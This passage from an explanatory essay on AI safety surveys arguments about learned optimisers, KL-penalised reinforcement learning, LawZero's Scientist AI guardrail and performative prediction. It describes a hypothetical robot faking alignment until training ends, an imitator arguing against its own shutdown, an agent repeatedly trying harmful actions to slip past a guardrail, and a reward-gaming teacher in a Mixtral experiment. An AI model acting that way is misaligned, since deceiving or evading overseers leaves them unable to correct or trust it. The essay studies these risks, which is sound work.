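The most influential of the six arguments comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines a learned optimiser as a trained network that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. This is close to the inward definition of goal-directed behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. AlphaGo Zero's search code is an optimiser but not a learned one, because programmers wrote it. The objective inside a learned optimiser can differ from the training objective and still produce the same behaviour during training, as with the AI trained to paint a barn red.

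Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to explain when training might produce a search. P is the total effort that training puts into the network, and N is the number of different situations it has to handle, each of which needs its own solution. If the network does an amount x of searching for itself, training must first spend f(x) on building that ability. The effort that goes into each situation is then:

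(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose training has a total optimisation power, P, of 1,000, and building a search that adds 10 in each situation uses 400 of it. With 10 situations, training without a search puts 100 into each one, while training with a search gives 60 + 10 = 70. With 100 situations, the figures are 10 without a search and 16 with one. In this model, the broader the training, the more it favours search over fixed habits. This gives some support to Drexler's approach of keeping each system's task narrow, which Hubinger and colleagues mention, though they accept that the model makes many questionable assumptions.

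"Risks from Learned Optimization", by Hubinger and colleagues, is less reassuring about imitation learners, which train on a huge variety of human behaviour, including people's searches for ways to get what they want. It suggests that a network able to reason about those searches could reuse the same machinery for searches of its own. Experiments are needed to find out whether real networks do this.

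### An optimiser that hides its objective

Hubinger and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a learned optimiser behaves well in training so that training won't change it. In their example, a robot runs five times on a small grid. Its trainers want it to go to corner A, but its internal objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. The trainers can modify it only after the first two runs.

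If the robot goes to B on the first run, the trainers change its objective and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, it can go to B on the next three. A robot that knows all this will therefore go to A until training ends.

For this to happen, Hubinger and colleagues say, the system must meet three conditions:

- Its objective extends past the next change to its weights.
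- It has some model of the fact that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and of what that objective is.
- It expects the threat of modification to end at some point.

They claim only that deceptive alignment could happen. Their examples also involve reinforcement learning, as Cohen and Hutter note, so the argument has to be extended to cover imitation. Cohen and Hutter extend it by imagining a network with one part that computes what a human would do and another, the "subagent", that decides whether to output this. During training, the subagent always outputs what the human would do. After release, it outputs something else when a good opportunity comes.

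One of their replies, which resembles the argument for Model N, is that learning to predict people would not teach the subagent that it will still exist after the next change to its weights. It could act as if the world ends when the current prediction is finished. It would then have no later opportunity to wait for, so the first condition on the list would not be met.

Cohen and Hutter also reply that training would gradually remove the subagent. Throughout training, its only useful work is approving the human imitation, and they say "a rock could do that". The network would predict better if the subagent's weights did something else, such as spotting exceptions. The subagent can't protect those weights, because its only choice is whether to approve the imitation. If it withholds approval, the prediction gets worse and training corrects it. If it approves, it has no control over how training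 changes each of its many weights.

Hubinger and colleagues had reached a different conclusion about this stage. Once a deceptive system imitates perfectly, its real objective no longer affects its outputs, so training puts little pressure on that objective to change, and they say it may "crystallize". In the introduction's one-weight example, the rule likewise left w alone whenever changing w couldn't affect the prediction.

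Both forces seem real, and it isn't obvious which would be stronger. Error reduction alone won't remove a part that doesn't affect the error. But many training procedures also shrink every weight slightly at each step, as the last term in AlphaGo Zero's formula does. If each step removes 0.01% of an unused weight, about 37% of it remains after 10,000 steps. Hubinger and colleagues also allow for random drift and a general pressure towards simpler networks, either of which could gradually remove the objective.

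Cohen and Hutter hedge this point more than any other, calling it "not a knockdown argument" because it depends on how engineers build the network. In some designs the same weights do several jobs, so the subagent might share its weights with the part that imitates humans. They still expect the subagent to fade. Similarly, if a network learns to identify the subject of a picture and the artist of a recording, and training then continues with pictures only, it will gradually get worse at recognising artists.

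This comparison is only partly convincing. The ability to recognise artists fades because later training doesn't use it, but an imitator keeps using its planning ability whenever it predicts a person who plans, so only its hidden objective should fade. Hubinger and colleagues also stress that a learned optimiser is the whole network, not a small agent inside it. If a single search both produces the imitation and serves the hidden objective, there may be no separate subagent for training to remove. Even so, a network that only imitates has less to compute than one that also looks for chances to stop imitating, which is some reason to expect training to favour it.

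### The other three arguments

Christiano makes the strangest argument, which he thinks may be correct. A predictor must consider many explanations of its data, including that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting the data and will someday insert false outputs to influence our world. Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings would have to pick our world out of all the possible ones, which is just as hard as describing our world directly. An explanation without the beings is therefore simpler, and a good predictor should prefer it.

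David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) suggests that an imitator might learn a slightly wrong version of human planning. For example, a person might plan a month ahead, while the imitator learns to plan with no time limit, which is simpler to describe. Krueger allows that such mistakes might be fairly harmless. Cohen and Hutter answer that a system clever enough to take over the world should be able to tell human plans from optimal ones, and that the training data are full of people who don't plan optimally.

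Cohen and Hutter take the last argument from Gwern's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), which is meant to stretch the imagination, not to forecast anything. The argument is that a text predictor might treat its own recent outputs as the opening of a story about an AI takeover, and continue the story. They reply that it would continue as a human author would, and human authors don't know how to take over the world. They are right that the takeover wouldn't succeed, but a system with access to real tools could do a lot of damage while acting out a bad plan.

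### Imitators that keep learning

These replies all assume that the system remains an imitator. Steven Byrnes doubts that a pure imitator can do everything people want from AI. In a 2026 post, *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he notes that a person who spends months on a new subject is changing their brain the whole time. A trained imitator's weights are frozen, so it would have to reproduce the results of all that learning using only the text in its context window.

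Byrnes imagines training a language model on text with no linear algebra, then giving it several linear algebra textbooks as input and asking it questions that go beyond them. He predicts that the model would fail, because the concepts build on one another and it would have to make sense of them again for every word it produces. One reader replied that the model could write explanations for itself and build on them, as a person does with notes, but nobody had run the experiment.

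If Byrnes is right, developers will need systems whose weights keep changing during use, and the safety of those systems will depend on what drives the changes. For example, a program that learns Pac-Man by copying players who are kind to the ghosts, and then keeps improving by reinforcement learning on its score, will soon stop being kind to the ghosts. A system that learned only from new examples of human behaviour would still be an imitator, but developers might not choose that kind of system.

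The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. After six months, it is no longer the model its developers tested. Because the assistant learns from the consequences of its outputs, this is a form of reinforcement learning, even if it began as an imitator. Companies want systems that learn this way. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes a prediction by Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026.

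### Staying close to a predictor

Cohen and Hutter want regulators to treat imitation learners more lightly than systems that plan over the long term. A developer might hope to get the benefits of both by starting with an imitator and adding reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying too far from the original. Companies have commonly built chat assistants this way. But in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2025), Cohen, Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell found that the penalty is not a reliable restraint.

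The penalty is usually based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the new system's probabilities have moved from the original predictor's. If the predictor gives some behaviour a probability of 1 in 22,026 and the new system always does it, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 22,026, or about 10 nats.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley explain the effect of the penalty in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022). The best system under the penalty multiplies the predictor's probability for each output by e raised to the power of the reward, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the predictor gives an ordinary reply a probability of 99% and an odd one 1%, and the odd reply earns 5 more points of reward. Since e⁵ is about 148, the odd reply's probability rises to about 60%. If the predictor had given the odd reply a probability of exactly zero,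 it would have stayed at zero whatever the reward.

The penalty would work well if the predictor gave zero probability to everything a trustworthy human would never do. It can't, because in a new situation it has too little information to rule those things out. Training does little to fix this, because giving a probability of 1 in 22,026 to an action people never take adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit to the predictor's average loss. If actions were sampled directly from the predictor, this one would almost never occur, but reinforcement learning favors any action that increases reward, and can make an unlikely one common.

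Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an ideal predictor that considers every computable explanation of its data and favours the simple ones. The proof works roughly as follows:

1. Take any explanation of how the human behaves that fits the data so far.
2. Choose a simple event that has never happened, and write a second explanation that matches the first until the event occurs, then switches to maximising reward.
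3. The data can't tell the two explanations apart, because the event hasn't happened yet.
4. The second explanation is only slightly longer, so the predictor gives it a small but real share of its belief.

If the second explanation takes 20 extra bits to describe, its share of the probability is about a million times smaller than the first's. For a reinforcement learner, the penalty for switching to it is roughly 14 nats, and it doesn't grow with how long the system then runs. How well the human in the data behaved also makes no difference. More data help only by using up simple new events, which run out extraordinarily slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

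This gives Krueger's argument some support. Cohen and Hutter are probably right that a good imitator would rarely act on a simple, inhuman plan. But in a new situation it must still assign the plan a small probability, which is enough for a reinforcement learner to exploit.

The team also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an open language model. A reinforcement learner played a teacher in a written conversation with Mixtral, which played the student. The teacher earned reward according to how positive the student's replies sounded, and could diverge from Mixtral's predictions by a total of 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

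With an allowance of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which the scoring program rated as neutral, worth half the maximum. Because empty messages are very short, the teacher could collect this score many times in one conversation. It used most of its allowance at the beginning, because once the conversation had fallen silent, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. When another language model compared transcripts, it preferred Mixtral's original teacher to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time and to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time.

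A limit of 10 nats roughly restricts the teacher to behaviour that Mixtral would produce once in 22,000 conversations. But Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly answer a student with silence. So the reinforcement learner was close to the predictor but much further from the people the predictor imitated.

The experiment supports only part of the theory, because a silent teacher is not dangerous and silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximising reward. The proof also concerns an ideal predictor that no real computer could run. Cohen and colleagues answer that the ideal predictor is just an extremely careful and open-minded reasoner, so better real predictors may have more of the problem.

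Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of how the human behaves, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. Suppose one explanation gives "send the email" 90% and "delete it" 10%, while another gives 60% and 40%. The cautious imitator sends the email with 60% probability, deletes it with 10%, and asks a human for help the remaining 30% of the time. As long as the true explanation is in the set, anything the human would never do gets a probability of zero, and the penalty then keeps it there. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. Cohen and colleagues also accept that the imitator would sometimes have to stop and ask for help, and that staying close to human behaviour could limit how far it surpasses people.

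## A design for a predictor with no stake in outcomes

Cohen and Bengio have also worked on the Scientist AI, a design that estimates how likely statements about the world are to be true and does not use imitation at all. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded in 2025, is developing it.

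Bengio and colleagues think today's training methods can produce "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. People write to persuade, to bargain and sometimes to save their lives, so a network that learns to continue their text may pick up their drives. Cohen and Hutter had accepted that an accurate imitator might argue against its own shutdown, but they asked only whether it would cause extinction. Later training rewards answers that human raters like, which also strengthens the network's tendency to flatter.

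On this view, whether error reduction is harmless depends on which errors training reduces. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), illustrates this with a classifier that has no preference between its answers when trained on the ordinary logarithmic score, but does when its designers give one category double weight. The overview defines a system as goal-directed if it favours one outcome over another when all else is equal. This is a much weaker requirement than the outward definition, which the double-weighted classifier doesn't meet because it doesn't find ways round obstacles.

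### Facts and claims

Before the Scientist AI trains on a source, software rewrites the source as a statement that is true whether or not the source was right. Bengio and colleagues call this step contextualisation. If a web page contains the claim that the Earth is flat, the rewritten statement is that the claim appeared on that page on a certain date. Plain factual statements come only from direct measurements, completed computations and proofs.

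If the internet filled up with flat-Earth pages, ordinary next-word training would teach a model to say that the Earth is flat. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that with contextualised data, the extra pages would only teach the model more about the people who write them. The model would likewise treat a passage about wanting to survive as evidence about its author instead of as an example to copy.

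Most human knowledge would reach the system as claims, so it needs a way to judge whether a claim is true from the fact that someone made it. For each recorded claim X, training has to include "X is true" among the possible explanations for the claim and give it a probability. Suppose there is a 50% probability that a drug lowers fever. A journal then reports that it does, and journals like this one report such an effect 80% of the time when it is real and 20% of the time when it isn't. The probability rises to 80%. If the drug's manufacturer then makes the same claim in an advertisement, the probability stays at 80%, because the manufacturer would have made the claim whether or not the drug worked.

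Bengio and colleagues expect facts to explain the data better than habits of speech do, because one fact about a drug can account for claims in many journals and languages. They acknowledge that this assumption needs testing. It is least secure for things nobody can measure, such as a politician's motives, where the system might learn to treat "X is true" as meaning little more than "reliable sources say X". They suggest checking whether the system's answers stay consistent when testers rephrase, translate or contradict a statement. They also specify what contextualisation must achieve, but give no algorithm for it.

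### Predicting, explaining and withholding

The central component is the Predictor, a neural network that starts with random weights. It receives a question and some context, and returns a probability. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a set of starting beliefs, called the prior, given all the training data. The prior covers a vast range of causal models of the world and can favour those with shorter descriptions. No computer could calculate this posterior exactly, so the Predictor approximates it.

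Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest, even if its answers are wrong, as long as those answers depend on the prior, the data and the kind of model, and never on their effects.

For questions that need reasoning, a second trained component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might bear on the answer. Suppose the question is whether an antibiotic will cure a patient, and the Explainer proposes "the infection is bacterial". The Predictor estimates a 70% probability that this statement is true. It puts the probability of a cure at 90% if the statement is true and 10% if it is false. The overall probability of a cure is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66%. The full system averages over several sets of such statements and can show them to the user as its reasoning.

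Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the Explainer, which they call the generator, to be neutral. It can produce misleading or self-serving arguments as long as the Predictor evaluates them fairly. If the Predictor's probabilities were exact, the answer would be the same whichever statements the Explainer chose. Because the probabilities are approximate, an Explainer that repeatedly left out inconvenient considerations could still bias the answer.

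A scaffold sends questions to the Predictor and controls which answers to release. It also uses the Predictor as a guardrail, by querying it for the probability of a specified harm with and without the release of an answer. Suppose that probability is 0.1% without the answer and 1% with it. Releasing the answer then raises the odds of harm about tenfold, which adds 2.3 to their natural logarithm. If the designers have set the limit on this increase at 1, the scaffold withholds the answer. This rule assumes that withholding is the safe choice, which might not be true in a hospital emergency.

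The scaffold also helps answer the argument that very good prediction requires steering. Bengio and colleagues accept that a useful system has to search databases, run code and gather evidence, but they leave these choices to the scaffold, whose code people can inspect. If a trained component picks the searches, it should be judged only by whether they make the answer more accurate. This keeps the steering visible, but it means the scaffold's code has to be safe too.

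### What training may not reward

Under consequence-invariant training, the effects of releasing a prediction never influence which predictor the training process selects. This forbids developers from:

- rewarding or penalising the Predictor for what happens after people see its answers, which excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes;
- rewarding it for effects that somebody merely predicts or hopes for, including the prevention of harm;
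- choosing between saved versions according to how they performed after release, even if the measure is accuracy;
- feeding the results of its released answers back into the same training run.

In this design, only the guardrail acts to prevent harm, and the predictor gets no reward for preventing it. Such a reward would favor forecasts that make people act safely, even if they were less accurate, and overseers could no longer trust the forecasts to be accurate.

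Training can still teach the Predictor about consequences, including those of its own answers. Training questions can include how likely a bank run would be if the system announced a 70% chance of one. The scaffold then handles cases where a forecast changes the thing it forecasts, which is called performative prediction. Developers can also record what happens after release and train a later Predictor on the records. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is still an open problem.

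The paper also defines the property mathematically, as a symmetry. If the prior gives two futures equal probability, swapping their labels throughout would not change how consequence-invariant training proceeds, so the training can't be biased toward either one.

One of the paper's examples is a number that moves up or down by 1 at each step. Within limits, the forecast sets the odds, so announcing a 70% chance of "up" produces a 70% chance of "up". A predictor could steer the number towards 5 by forecasting mostly "up" below 5 and mostly "down" above it. All its forecasts would be accurate, so training for accuracy alone would not correct this. But the setup treats up and down symmetrically, and a predictor that respects this symmetry has to match any pull towards 5 with an equal pull towards −5. It therefore can't steer the number to 5 from every starting point.

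The same symmetry would allow a predictor to keep pushing the number back to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The requirement also applies to the training process, and a half-trained predictor can break the symmetry through uneven mistakes. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the property would be hard to verify from a system's answers. They also haven't fully worked out how the symmetry relates to the list of forbidden practices.

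### The bound on dangerous predictors

A network with random weights is very unlikely to have a lasting goal, because pursuing one takes many coordinated choices. The ideal posterior has no goal either. The remaining risk is that training might accidentally produce a learned optimiser in a network between these two extremes.

The paper's main theorem concerns these networks. It calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with withholding every answer. At every step of training, the chance of having a dangerous predictor is then at most

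C × R

Loss measures how far a predictor is from the honest posterior. In the theorem, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss among networks with random starting weights, and C is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If R is one in a million and C is 100, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in 10,000.

The short proof sorts the possible predictors into narrow bands of similar loss. Before training, the dangerous share of each band is at most R, and training multiplies that share by at most C. After training, the dangerous share is therefore at most C × R in every band, and so also on average across the bands. The theorem is correct, but it's useful only if C and R are small, and nobody has measured either.

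Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm usually takes many mistakes that fit together. They imagine using the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 healthy users over 100 critical turns each. The guardrail would have to misjudge 10,000 replies as safe for all of that harm to occur. If each mistake had an independent one-in-a-hundred chance, the probability of making them all would be 10^−20,000.

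They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But a network's mistakes often share a cause. If one misconception, such as treating steady flattery as harmless, led to all 10,000 mistakes, the relevant number would be the chance of that misconception, which might also be one in a hundred.

### How coordinated the mistakes must be

The paper derives an exact formula for the share in an idealised case. It represents a predictor's departure from the honest posterior as a vector in a space with many dimensions, each an independent way of being wrong. Only a few of these dimensions matter for harm. The coordination score is the fraction of the vector's squared length that lies in those few, and a predictor is dangerous if its score is high enough.

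Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions, 10 of them relevant to harm, and the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction. The average score is 10/1,000, or 0.01. For any higher score v, the share of predictors that reach it is at most

exp(−500 × [v ln(v/0.01) + (1 − v) ln((1 − v)/0.99)])

If danger requires a score of 0.5, the expression in square brackets is about 1.614 and the bound is about e⁻⁸⁰⁷, which has 350 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit. If a score of 0.02 is enough, the expression is about 0.0039 and the bound is about 0.14. In that case, training that multiplied the dangerous share by a little over 7 would push the bound past 1, making it uninformative.

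| Score needed for danger | Bound on the dangerous share | Enrichment that makes the bound useless |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about e⁻⁸⁰⁷ | about e⁸⁰⁷ |
| 0.05 | about one in a billion | about a billion |
| 0.02 | about 0.14 | about 7 |

The argument therefore depends heavily on how coordinated mistakes must be to cause harm. A score of 0.5 means that half of a predictor's total error falls on the 1% of dimensions that matter for harm, while a score of 0.02 means that 2% does, which is only twice the average. The calculation does not determine which figure is closer to the truth.

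Real predictors answer far more than 1,000 questions, which could tighten the bound a great deal. With 100,000 dimensions, 1,000 of them relevant, even a threshold of 0.02 gives a bound of about e⁻¹⁹⁶. But each dimension is an independent way of being wrong, and a shared misconception can make a huge number of questions behave like one dimension. Bengio and colleagues also warn that the bound could fail if the harmful mistakes barely affect the loss.

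Turner's network that learned to add is another reason for caution, because training found a rule that looks impossibly rare if you count the alternatives. But that rule was useful, so the example is not evidence that training would favour dangerous predictors.

### Assumptions and exclusions

Bengio and colleagues argue for a small C because training has no signal favouring dangerous predictors. Training could favour them only if being dangerous happened to be linked to something it does respond to. Hubinger and colleagues' work on learned optimisers suggests one possible link. If the networks that improve fastest also tend to contain a general-purpose search, training would favour that search without any information about consequences. Developers could look for such links by checking whether the measurements that guide training also predict which networks are dangerous.

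The paper argues that a hidden learned optimiser would still have to get harmful plans past the guardrail. Either its aims would show up in the Explainer's statements, or the Predictor would have to keep underestimating harm. Training must include questions about harm, so these underestimates would raise the loss. This is a stronger safeguard than relying on a bad subroutine to disappear. But Bengio and colleagues accept that a network might hold knowledge that never appears in words, so its stated reasoning could be incomplete.

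To test the claim that R is small, they propose training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones at each level of loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

They also assume that the posterior is adequate. It has to draw on enough data to recognise the relevant dangers, and a guardrail using it has to keep the total risk low over the system's whole period of use. Checking each answer separately doesn't guarantee that the total risk stays low. An answer that adds 0.01 to the log-odds of harm would easily pass a limit of 1, but if the effects of a thousand such answers added up, they would raise the log-odds by 10, making the odds of harm about 22,000 times higher. Bengio and colleagues say that designers must check or assume the second condition for each use.

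The theorem covers only hidden goals in a single Predictor. The paper leaves out:

- people who deliberately misuse an honest system;
- honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power;
- training data that someone has chosen to produce a harmful result;
- questions designed to fool the system;
- several Predictors interacting;
- agents built on top of the Predictor.

Excluding trick questions is a problem for a guardrail, because the AI it monitors may be looking for a way past it. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000, independently each time. An agent that tries 10,000 harmful actions has about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Its operators would probably notice thousands of refusals first, but only if someone is watching for them.

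### From predictor to agent

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the guardrail as a way to monitor other companies' AI agents, and says that LawZero is now researching agents of its own. In an April 2026 interview, Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin how an honest predictor could become an agent. The system would estimate how likely each available action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and use these estimates to choose what to do.

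The goals would be in the questions, where people can read them. But a system that picks the highest-scoring action out of thousands will tend to pick one the Predictor has overrated. Bengio said that similar mathematics could provide guarantees for such an agent, but the July paper leaves these agents to future work.

Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as solid in practice as in theory, and think it may arrive too late to matter because leading models improve quickly and cost so much to match. He also asked Bengio why AI companies weren't investing in it if it would make systems more capable as well as safer. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics and that competition keeps companies focused on small changes to their current methods. Those reasons may explain the lack of investment, but they aren't evidence that the Scientist AI would be as capable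 as the companies' own models. LawZero says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The paper doesn't support a claim that strong, because its accuracy results assume enough data and computing power and it includes no experiments.

Money is less of an obstacle than it was. At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists, and Bengio thought a model on the scale of the leading ones would cost billions. In September, Canada and Germany committed C$300 million, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026). NVIDIA had donated computing resources in July, which LawZero said would help it train and evaluate "core components" of the system.

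Scientist AI still has no public prototype. In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed theoretical work and a study of whether existing language models can detect changes to their internal activity, but no working system. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

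## Whether reducing error can reward changing the world

A forecaster can lower its error by improving its forecasts or by making the world easier to forecast. The one-weight predictor could only improve its forecasts, because its target was fixed. But publishing a forecast of a bank run or a traffic jam can change whether it happens. Bengio and colleagues guard against this with consequence-invariant training, a precaution that matters only if ordinary training would reward a predictor for influencing what it predicts.

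### A forecast that moves its target

Suppose a newspaper publishes a probability, p, that a bank will suffer a run, in which customers rush to withdraw their money. A higher forecast worries more readers into withdrawing, so suppose the true probability is 0.1 + 0.8p. The chance of a run is then 10% if the forecast is 0%, and 90% if the forecast is 100%.

The newspaper's developers start with ordinary retraining. They publish forecasts for many similar banks, record how many suffer runs, and adjust the forecaster to match the records, ignoring the forecasts' effect on runs. If the first version forecasts a 90% chance of a run, 82% of the banks suffer one. The second version therefore forecasts 82%, and the rate falls to 75.6%. Each round shrinks the forecast's distance from 50% by a fifth, so the forecasts settle at 50%. Half the banks then suffer runs, as forecast. Each forecast is 0.5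 away from the outcome, so the squared error is always 0.25.

Now suppose the developers release many versions, each with its own fixed forecast and its own group of banks, and keep the version with the lowest error. The expected squared error is:

(0.1 + 0.8p)(1 − p)² + (0.9 − 0.8p)p² = 0.1 + 0.6p(1 − p)

| Forecast | True chance of a run | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
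| 25% | 30% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The only forecast that gives the right probability also has the highest error. Selection favours a version that calls every bank safe or one that calls every run certain. Both give the wrong probability, but they push the outcome towards near-certainty, which makes it easier to forecast than a coin flip. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that a predictor can pass very demanding tests of calibration and still have the largest possible error after release.

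The two extreme forecasts tie in this example, but a small change can give the harmful one a lower error. If the true chance is 0.15 + 0.8p, the expected error is 0.15 for a forecast of 0% and 0.05 for a forecast of 100%. Selecting for accuracy then favours the forecaster that causes bank runs, although nobody involved wants a bank to fail.

Scoring forecasts by their surprise doesn't remove the problem, even though a rain forecaster scored this way does best by reporting their true estimate. In the original bank example, announcing 4% instead of 50% lowers the average surprise from 1 bit to about 0.66 bits, although the true chance is then about 13%.

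### Learning and steering

Economists worried about this long before machine learning existed. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) begins with Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed that if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will still come true after it is published, as 50% does for the banks. Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the problem into machine learning in 2020 and named it performative prediction.

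A newly released model's error is its error on data collected under the old model plus the change in error that its release causes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call reducing the first part "learning" and reducing the second "steering".

Suppose the newspaper uses the 50% forecaster and considers replacing it with the 0% one. On the existing records, in which half the banks suffered runs, the 0% forecaster has an error of 0.5, twice that of the current one. After its release, runs become rarer and its error falls to 0.1, so steering contributes −0.4. Training on the existing records would therefore reject the 0% forecaster, even though comparing results after release would favor it.

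Developers therefore have to do something extra before steering is rewarded. Records made under one model don't show how people would respond to another, so developers generally have to try several models to find the one with the lowest error after release. A company that tests versions on live users and keeps the most accurate one is doing this, whether or not it intends to.

The reward for steering also depends on how much influence the predictor has. A weather network can't affect the rain, so it can gain nothing by steering. A video service has more influence because it displays the videos it expects people to watch, and displaying them brings in viewers. Traffic forecasts can make themselves wrong, as when an app predicts that a road will be quiet and drivers switch to that road and fill it.

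Language models can influence their own future training data, since some of what they write ends up in later datasets. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a proof that, under certain assumptions, a repeatedly retrained generative model stabilizes if the share of generated data is small enough. The proof doesn't guarantee that the stable model will represent people accurately.

### What a score-maximising forecaster would announce

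*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) considers a forecaster that knows its forecasts affect outcomes and chooses the forecast with the highest expected score. A scoring rule is "strictly proper" if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts don't affect outcomes. The paper proves that for every such rule, there are situations in which the only honest forecast scores worse than a dishonest one. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly honest.

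When there are only two outcomes, designers can reduce the problem by choosing a rule that keeps the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as they like, but the same mistake then carries very different penalties at different probabilities. To use such a rule with a human expert, they might have to offer millions of dollars for accuracy near a probability of two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities.

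These results assume a forecaster that already maximises its score and understands its influence, which is close to assuming the agency in question. The same paper finds that, under suitable conditions, repeated retraining and gradient descent lead to honest forecasts.

An honest forecast can still cause harm. In a version of the bank example that Oesterheld and colleagues use, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all come true. Retraining moves the forecast down to 10% if it starts slightly below 60%, and up to 90% if it starts slightly above. The difference matters a great deal to the bank, but here it comes from the starting point, and the training process doesn't search for either result.

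*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) addresses a related problem, in which someone asks for a forecast of what each option would lead to, then picks one. A lone forecaster may gain by misdescribing the options so that the person picks one with a predictable result. The paper proposes having forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest, where one's gain is another's loss. No forecaster then gains an advantage by making the outcome easier for everyone to predict.

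### When an outer loop rewards influence

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether actual training procedures would lead a predictor to exploit its influence on its own future data. They built small "unit tests" in which this influence was easy to exploit, so that a failure to exploit it would be evidence about the training procedure.

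In the supervised test, a predictor outputs two numbers at each step. Both targets vary randomly around zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the predictor outputs more than 0.5 for one target, the other target becomes exactly 0 at the next step. If both targets normally have a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error at the current step and removes 1 at the next. Over many steps, the false prediction gives the lowest total error.

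Ordinary training almost never found this strategy, because training corrects each prediction using the error at the same step, and at that step the false prediction only increases the error. The false prediction reduces error at later steps, but the training rule does not link that reduction to the earlier prediction.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. With large populations and short intervals, the predictors often failed the test, although the formula for the error had not changed. A learner whose earlier predictions had made its current target easier to predict would score well, and the outer loop would copy it.

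Their second test used reinforcement learning that counted only the immediate reward. An agent played repeatedly against its own previous move. Defecting always earned 0.5 more in the current round than cooperating, but it lowered the next round's reward by 1. An agent trained only on the current round should defect. Agents trained with the basic algorithm did, but population-based training often produced agents that cooperated with their future selves.

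Another algorithm, Q-learning, mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs without any outer loop. It usually repeated its previous action, so its records associated cooperation with rewards that earlier cooperation had earned. This happened only with a particular starting state and an artificial first memory. The result is weak evidence about how often the problem would occur, but it shows that considering only immediate rewards doesn't always prevent it.

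The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step, so a learner that makes its target easier passes the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, and it eliminated the Q-learning failures. It was less reliable with only ten learners and a replacement round after every step, and agents in that setting still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

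Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked the recommendations became more likely to return. The recommender was a small network trained to predict clicks. Adding population-based training made its accuracy improve faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way had changed their users more than equally accurate ones trained without it. Context swapping did not help here, perhaps because the copies of the service developed different audiences and needed different recommendations.

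The simulation was built to let recommendations change people, so it can't show how strongly they do so on a real news service. Its useful result is the difference between the two training procedures. Developers who keep the click predictor with the best live accuracy may be adding an outer loop, even if every predictor they test learned only by reducing error.

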